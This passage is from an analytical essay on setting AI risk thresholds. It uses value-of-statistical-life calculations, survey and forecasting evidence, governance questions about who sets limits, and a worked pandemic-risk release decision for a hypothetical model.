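The comparison with a VSL can still reveal an imbalance. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million a life, 2,000 deaths are equivalent to $28 billion of damage, and $50 billion of damage is equivalent to about 3,500 deaths. Yet OpenAI would treat an attack that killed 2,000 people as severe harm, but not a cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage. To treat the two kinds of harm alike, OpenAI would have to lower the dollar figure. It may have good reasons not to, since deaths, unlike financial losses,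 are irreversible.

Whatever ratio they imply, the definitions settle only how bad an event must be, not how likely it may be.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use probabilities without relying on them too heavily. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then trace the steps from a model's abilities to harm, and work out which abilities would push the risk above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those abilities become the capability thresholds, which the company uses for day-to-day decisions.

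Here is how it might work for ransomware attacks on hospitals, with invented numbers. Suppose that a regulator allows a model to add at most $100 million of expected harm a year. Each year criminals make 200 attempts, and a successful attack costs $50 million and kills two patients on average. With the Department of Transportation's VSL, each success does $78.4 million of harm. The most by which the model may raise the success rate is

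$100 million ÷ (200 × $78.4 million) = 0.64 percentage points

If safeguards stop nine out of ten criminals from using the model, the limit rises to 6.4 points. Testers can then measure how much the model helps people of similar skill in a simulated network, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability that produces this gain. The VSL works well enough in this case because it changes the limit modestly, from 1 point when deaths are left out to 0.64 when they are counted, and because the risk to any one patient is small.

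Koessler and colleagues argue that starting from risk would make companies' safety spending more consistent, avoid locking in particular safeguards too early, and stop companies from deciding what is acceptable after they have seen the results. They think current risk estimates are too unreliable for thresholds to do more than inform release decisions. Whoever sets the thresholds must still decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty. A VSL can help with the first two where the harm is bounded, but not with uncertainty.

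Rather than wait for better estimates, a company can set provisional thresholds now, separately for each kind of harm, and revise them as evidence comes in. An imperfect threshold that prevents an intolerable harm is more valuable than a precise one set after the harm has occurred.

Experts like the general idea of AI risk thresholds but disagree about the details. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 specialists in autumn 2024, mostly from an OECD expert network, and 166 took part. They rated up to 98 statements on a five-point scale. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold with different purposes, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies should disclose when a model exceeds one. The statements covered several possible bases for a risk threshold, including cost-benefit analysis,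 expert opinion, limits in other industries and the public's preferences, but the experts reached no consensus on how to justify any specific threshold.

Fewer than half of those invited replied, and some who did reply left the questionnaire unfinished. It had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, so the results may overstate support for them. Some participants raised doubts about them without being asked.

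### Why a numerical limit attracts low estimates

Experts in the survey also warned that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose that the limit is 1 in 10,000 and a model's true risk is 1 in 3,000, so it ought to fail. Suppose too that risk estimates are honest but rough, landing within a factor of ten of the truth about two times in three. The chance that the model passes depends on how the company uses its estimates:

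| Rule | Chance that the unsafe model passes |
|---|---|
| One estimate | 30% |
| Lowest of three independent estimates | 66% |
| Middle one of three | 22% |
| One estimate, which must be ten times below the limit | 6% |
| Lowest of three, which must be ten times below the limit | 18% |

A company that commissions three risk analyses and finds the most optimistic one most persuasive will usually release the model. A safety margin like the one in the EU code helps a great deal, as does deciding in advance how to combine the estimates, but neither corrects an error that all the analysts share.

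Capability thresholds are open to similar pressure, as Anthropic's record illustrates. In February 2026, the company rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. METR noted that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Anthropic later downgraded another verdict from February. According to Constantin (2026), its filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors. A risk estimate that assumed those filters were on would have been too low, even if the rest of the analysis was careful.

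By August, the question was whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. The company's public report put the acceleration below a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated from the private version that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

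Anthropic had also revised the definition of this threshold in April and again in July. The July change clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, which is a reasonable aim, but a suspicious observer could object to a company redefining a threshold it is approaching. However, in November, during its stock market flotation, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold without waiting for a model that clearly crossed it, which is hard to explain if the company only wanted a low estimate.

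Outside review is the most common remedy, and its value depends on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a later study with much fuller access, reports that METR could publish its main conclusions but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That reason may be sound, but without the evidence the public has to trust METR's judgement rather than check it.

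Anthropic's policy requires an outside organisation with no financial interest in the company to review any heavily redacted report on a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. Amodei wants legislation to require testing, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which deters companies from lying but not from sincerely underestimating the risk. A regulator could go further by choosing the analysts itself and making the company pay for them, so that analysts don't need to give reassuring answers to win their next contract.

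### Who may choose the number

Companies know the most about their models and can revise a threshold quickly, but they also profit from setting it high. Amodei has said that AI companies lack incentives to be honest about the risks, given the money and power at stake, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Even if they are scrupulous, they are deciding how much danger to accept on behalf of people who have no say in appointing them.

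*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, finds that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk after weighing it against the technology's advantages. Companies then have to prove that their products meet the standard, and inspectors check. AI, by contrast, relies mainly on companies governing themselves. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds. The experts in the Oxford survey generally thought that neither companies nor governments should decide alone.

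A national regulator has a democratic mandate only in its own country. If the US government accepted a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a global catastrophe, about 96% of the people exposed would have had no vote in the decision. Americans would get most of the early profits and tax revenue from the leading companies.

The VSL only seems to avoid this problem. It is based on people's own choices, but mostly those of workers who received extra pay for accepting risk. An agency that uses it to approve a model's release is treating those workers' consent as if it covered people who never consented.

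Paying people would be a more honest use of the figure, and for small risks it is feasible. If a model exposed each of 340 million Americans to a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death, a VSL of $14.2 million would entitle each of them to $142 a year:

340 million × $142 = $48 billion a year

Compensating all eight billion people, at an income-adjusted VSL of $2 million, would cost $160 billion. A tax on AI companies could raise that much if the industry is as valuable as its supporters expect, and having to pay would give companies a strong reason to reduce the risk. But at a risk of 1%, Americans alone would be owed $48 trillion, far more than the country produces in a year, and many would want more than the VSL implies for a risk that large. Payment also wouldn't amount to consent, since anyone who turned down the $142 would still face the same danger.

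Another possibility is to ask people what risk they would accept, and polls give a rough idea of the answer. In a survey of 2,000 Americans that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and "proven safe" is an easy phrase to agree with. Taken literally, it would set the threshold at zero risk, which no technology meets.

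Such polls show that the public wants much more caution than a break-even test would require, but they don't give a specific limit on risk. A pollster could ask whether people would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe in return for faster medical progress. As in VSL surveys, the answers would probably be unreliable because few respondents have a feel for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

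Citizens' panels might do better. Members could spend several days hearing from developers, critics and patients waiting for new treatments, and compare the risk with those society already tolerates from reactors and aircraft. Their conclusion would still bind people who disagreed, as any public decision does. But a regulator who adopted it could tell the people exposed that others with no stake in the company had weighed the risk for them.

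## A worked release decision: a model that could help cause a pandemic

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover biological weapons, and forecasters have estimated how the risk of a human-caused epidemic changes with AI's abilities and safeguards. An analyst can use those estimates in a VSL calculation to reach a release decision. This example assumes a developer whose model would bring society $50 billion of benefits a year but would also make an epidemic more likely.

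### The forecasts

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They asked how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028, and how the answer would change if AI gained certain abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, gives the experts' median answers:

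| Situation | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

A developer controls only some of the safeguards. Companies would keep their models' weights private and block attempts to trick the models into helping, but governments of major economies would also have to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

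Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, so the condition for the 1.5% forecast already held when the study came out.

A later trial suggests that test scores exaggerate the practical help that novices get from AI. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks. The three most important tasks were finished by 6.6% of those with only the internet and 5.2% of those who also had AI models, a difference that was not statistically significant. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their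 median would be 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised the success rate fivefold, to 25%. The trial used models from summer 2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models now on sale.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to support a numerical threshold for biological risk, because nobody has observed how often people attempt sophisticated biological attacks, how often the attacks succeed or how many people they kill. They sketch a future threshold based on the factor by which a model multiplies the chance of a successful attack, such as two. Using a ratio avoids pricing deaths, but it treats doubling a 1 in a billion risk the same as doubling a 1 in 100 risk.

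### From probabilities to dollars

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points. If every such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the expected loss would be

1.2% × 100,000 × $13 million = $15.6 billion a year

In the influenza scenario, safeguards lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, which is worth

0.85% × 100,000 × $13 million = $11.05 billion a year

The release therefore looks worthwhile even without safeguards, since $15.6 billion is well below $50 billion. The calculation assumes that this model adds the whole 1.2 points, which may overstate the developer's responsibility. The forecasts describe a world in which AI has these abilities, so only the first model to bring them could add that much. However, the calculation leaves out economic damage, which was enormous in the Covid-19 pandemic.

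A bigger problem is the death toll. The forecasters' question set 100,000 deaths as a minimum, so the average must be higher. The break-even formula gives the highest added probability that $50 billion a year would justify:

| Average deaths | Break-even probability | Without safeguards (1.2 points added) | With safeguards (0.1 points added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.8% | Passes | Passes |
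| 2.5 million | 0.15% | Fails | Passes |
| 10 million | 0.038% | Fails | Fails |
| 8 billion | About 5 in 10 million | Fails | Fails |

The answer on release changes from yes to no at an average of about 320,000 deaths without safeguards and about 3.8 million with them. The second figure is very rough because it depends on a 0.1-percentage-point gap between two rounded medians, 0.3% and 0.4%. Before rounding, the gap could be almost zero or nearly twice as large.

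### How many people would die

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) models attacks by individuals or very small groups. The model multiplies the number of people with the necessary skills by the share who would try, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths that would follow. Righetti assumes that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people on average, based mainly on past natural epidemics.

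In the main scenario, AI can coach science graduates through laboratory work and help them plan an attack. The number of people able to carry one out rises elevenfold, but the yearly probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained biologists. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, using a VSL of $8.75 million.

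Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The table values each increase at $13 million a death, together with the estimates based on Williams and colleagues:

| Estimate | Added deaths a year | Expected loss | Worth $50 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, 100,000 deaths per epidemic | 1,200 | $15.6 billion | Yes |
| Righetti's expert reviewers | 2,000 | $26 billion | Yes |
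| All of Righetti's reviewers | 6,000 | $78 billion | No |
| Righetti | 12,000 | $156 billion | No |
| Williams and colleagues, 2.5 million deaths per epidemic | 30,000 | $390 billion | No |
| Righetti, if AI also helps to discover new viruses | 50,000 | $650 billion | No |

These estimates are not independent. Righetti helped write the 2025 forecasting study and used its data, and the reviewers had read a draft of the model before giving their estimates.

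The estimates from Righetti and the reviewers are also differences between medians, but an expected loss requires a mean. In the main scenario, Righetti's 90% range is about 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the simulated results are roughly log-normal, which is common for quantities like this, the mean is about four times the median. Using the mean would raise the loss from $156 billion to more than $600 billion without changing any assumption about AI.

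Righetti attributes the model's wide ranges to uncertainty about how many trained biologists would attempt an attack and to the small chance of an enormous epidemic. Most methods put the average death toll between 1 million and 4.5 million, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

Forecasts from a 2022 tournament suggest an even heavier tail. The blog post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* gives a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 1 in 10,000 a year:

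1/10,000 × 800 million = 80,000 expected deaths a year

By comparison, a 0.3% chance of 100,000 deaths comes to only 300 expected deaths a year. If the developer's model raised the risk of these largest epidemics by a twentieth, from 1 in 10,000 to 1.05 in 10,000, it would add 4,000 expected deaths a year. Those deaths, valued at $52 billion, would alone outweigh the model's benefits, but no test of a model could detect a change in risk that small.

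### Disagreement among forecasters

The median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. That question covered both accidental and deliberate releases, and counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage even if they killed fewer than 100,000 people.

In the 2025 study, AI multiplies the median forecaster's estimate by five. If it did the same to every forecaster's estimate, one who started at 0.005% would expect the model to add 0.02 percentage points, and one who started at 1% would expect it to add 4 points. With 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the first would expect losses of $6.5 billion a year and the second $1.3 trillion. The first forecaster would release the model, and the second would refuse even if the model were worth twenty times as much.

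An analyst who trusted both forecasters equally would average the two losses and get about $650 billion, nearly all of it from the more worried one. Taking the median would give less weight to extreme estimates, which may be sensible if some people handle small probabilities badly. But the result would not be the expected loss that the VSL formula requires.

Forecasters' answers became noticeably closer after they had seen the trial's result and each other's estimates, but differences between groups can persist. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) infers from forecasts that superforecasters put the annual chance of entering a more dangerous period for biological risk at about 0.05%, and domain experts at about 0.46%.

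Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In 2025, forecasters on a platform run by the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 7% chance that bioengineering would cause a major biological event before 2030. That is more than 1% a year, but the question included diseases of animals and crops.

### Whose deaths count

An epidemic would spread beyond the country that approved the model. If 2.5 million deaths were distributed in proportion to population, about 106,000 would be American. Counting only American deaths raises the break-even probability from 0.15% to 3.6%, so the model would pass without any safeguards.

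The blog post on the 2022 forecasts shows the same gap in dollars. With a VSL of $7 million and a 3% discount rate, removing one hundredth of the risk that a pandemic kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 is worth $5 billion if only American deaths count and $130 billion if everyone's deaths count equally.

An analyst who leaves out foreign deaths should also leave out foreign benefits, because counting the whole world's benefits against one country's deaths would bias the test towards release. If Americans received $20 billion of the $50 billion, the break-even probability would be about 1.4%, not 3.6%. At 1.2 points, the model would still pass, but narrowly.

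Counting everyone requires choosing what value to use. W. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman have calculated values for countries around the world by scaling an American figure in proportion to income. With a $13 million American VSL, this method gives a value of $260,000 for a death in a country with a fiftieth of American income. If deaths were proportional to each country's population, the average value would be about $2 million and the break-even probability would be 1%.

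Under this method, a developer could also make its model more acceptable by moving the danger to poorer people, because the break-even probability depends on where people die. It would be 0.15% if all 2.5 million deaths were in the United States, but 7.7% if they were all in countries with a fiftieth of American income, where the loss would be $650 billion.

Scaling by income makes sense when a poor country is spending its own money. Forcing its government to pay for safety at American rates could leave less for vaccines or clean water, which may save lives more cheaply. The developer's decision is different because the people who profit are mostly not the people who would die. The lower figure measures what poor people could pay to be protected from the developer, but they might reasonably expect the developer to pay instead.

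A single value for everyone avoids this problem, but choosing $13 million rather than $2 million would still change the threshold by a factor of 6.5. Equal treatment has some precedent. As the blog post notes, the US government has counted harm to foreigners the same way as harm to citizens when pricing carbon emissions.

Even a single value can be very low. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the cost of a pandemic caused by AI at about $120 trillion, using Richard Posner's value of $50,000 per life. That implies about 2.4 billion deaths. At $13 million per life, the cost would be $31 quadrillion. At Posner's value, the hypothetical model would pass the break-even test with up to a 40% chance each year of causing an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people.

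### What the model is worth

The $50 billion benefit estimate deserves as much scrutiny as the estimate of deaths. A developer's revenue is the easiest figure to find, but it is not the same as what society gains.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model has 100 million users who each pay $200 a year, so revenue is $20 billion. Running it costs $15 billion. If users would have paid $600 on average, the service is worth $60 billion to them, and society's gain is

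$60 billion − $15 billion = $45 billion a year

Researchers can estimate the $600 with surveys or experiments that ask people the least money they would accept to give up the service for a month. The answers have the usual weaknesses of surveys and miss effects on other people, such as workers who lose their jobs or patients helped by a discovery.

The gain also depends on what users would have without the release. If an existing model with the same running costs would give them $48 billion of the $60 billion, the new model adds only $12 billion. A developer that counts only its model's marginal risk should count only its marginal benefit too. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, this smaller benefit lowers the break-even probability from 0.15% to 0.037%.

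Medical benefits could work in the other direction. If the model sped up research enough to save 10,000 lives a year, those lives would be worth $130 billion at the same VSL. When lives are on both sides, the VSL cancels out, and the break-even probability is simply

10,000 ÷ 2.5 million = 0.4%

That is higher than 0.15% but still below the 1.2 percentage points the model adds without safeguards. To justify those 1.2 points, the model would have to save at least 30,000 lives a year or provide $390 billion of other benefits.

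For AI as a whole, the sums are far larger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress was slow. If progress was rapid, the figure was 1%. The difference of 0.92 points comes to

0.92% × 800 million × $13 million = $96 trillion

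or about $15 trillion at a worldwide VSL of $2 million. Over four years, an extra 5% of world output would be worth about $23 trillion, which covers the lower sum but not the higher one. These forecasts include every kind of AI catastrophe, not only pandemics. The institute announced that its next survey would cover AI's benefits, which would allow a comparison based on forecasts of both.

### Which input matters most

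The starting point for this comparison is a benefit of $50 billion, 2.5 million deaths per epidemic and a VSL of $13 million for everyone, which give a break-even probability of 0.15%. Each row changes one input:

| Input | Range | Break-even probability | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deaths | 100,000 to 10 million | 3.8% to 0.038% | 100 |
| Yearly benefit | $12 billion to $500 billion | 0.037% to 1.5% | 42 |
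| Whose deaths count | Everyone's or only Americans' | 0.15% to 3.6% | 24 |
| VSL outside the United States | $13 million for everyone or an average of $2 million worldwide | 0.15% to 1% | 6.5 |
| US VSL | $6.6 million to $21.5 million | 0.30% to 0.09% | 3.3 |

The death toll changes the threshold most, and would change it far more if the range included extinction. The choice of American VSL, which economists have debated for decades, changes it least. Posner's $50,000 would alter that ranking, but no US agency uses a figure close to it.

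Forecasters disagree by a factor of about 200 on the estimate that the developer compares with the threshold. The table omits this disagreement because it does not change the threshold itself. A regulator could therefore set every input in the table by law and still have no agreed answer on whether a particular model exceeds the threshold.

### Buying safeguards and accepting what remains

The calculation is much more reliable for judging safeguards. Suppose the full set of safeguards costs $2 billion a year, including the value of legitimate research it blocks. It removes 0.85 percentage points of risk, so it is worth having if an epidemic would kill more than about 18,000 people on average. The forecasters' question covered only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, so uncertainty about the death toll cannot reverse the conclusion.

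Even sceptical forecasters would often accept the safeguards. If a forecaster starts from a risk of 0.005% and expects the safeguards to reduce it by the same proportion, the safeguards are worth $4.6 billion a year at 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. At 100,000 deaths, they are worth only about $180 million a year, so this forecaster would reject them.

The developer can't take credit for the entire reduction, because part of it comes from screening DNA orders. If the developer's own measures achieved a fifth of the reduction, they would be worth $2.2 billion a year at the minimum death toll and $55 billion at 2.5 million deaths. The forecasts do not show what the developer's share would be, so it would need to estimate that before choosing between, say, better filters and help for DNA suppliers.

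With the safeguards, a risk of about 0.1 percentage points remains. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, its expected cost is $32.5 billion a year. The safeguards cost another $2 billion, so the release passes the break-even test by $15.5 billion. The release adds about 1 in 3.2 million to the average person's annual risk of death worldwide, well within the level that Britain's HSE calls broadly acceptable.

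The release passes the VSL test but fails HSE's criterion for societal risk. Extended in proportion to larger death tolls, that criterion allows an event that kills 100,000 or more people once in 10 million years. The remaining risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, which is 10,000 times higher. HSE's criterion was meant for industrial sites, and a regulator might reasonably decide that a technology used worldwide should have a looser one, but the VSL gives no basis for choosing between the two standards. The $15.5 billion surplus would go mostly to the developer and its customers, while the people who might die in the epidemic include many who never used the model and had no say in its release.
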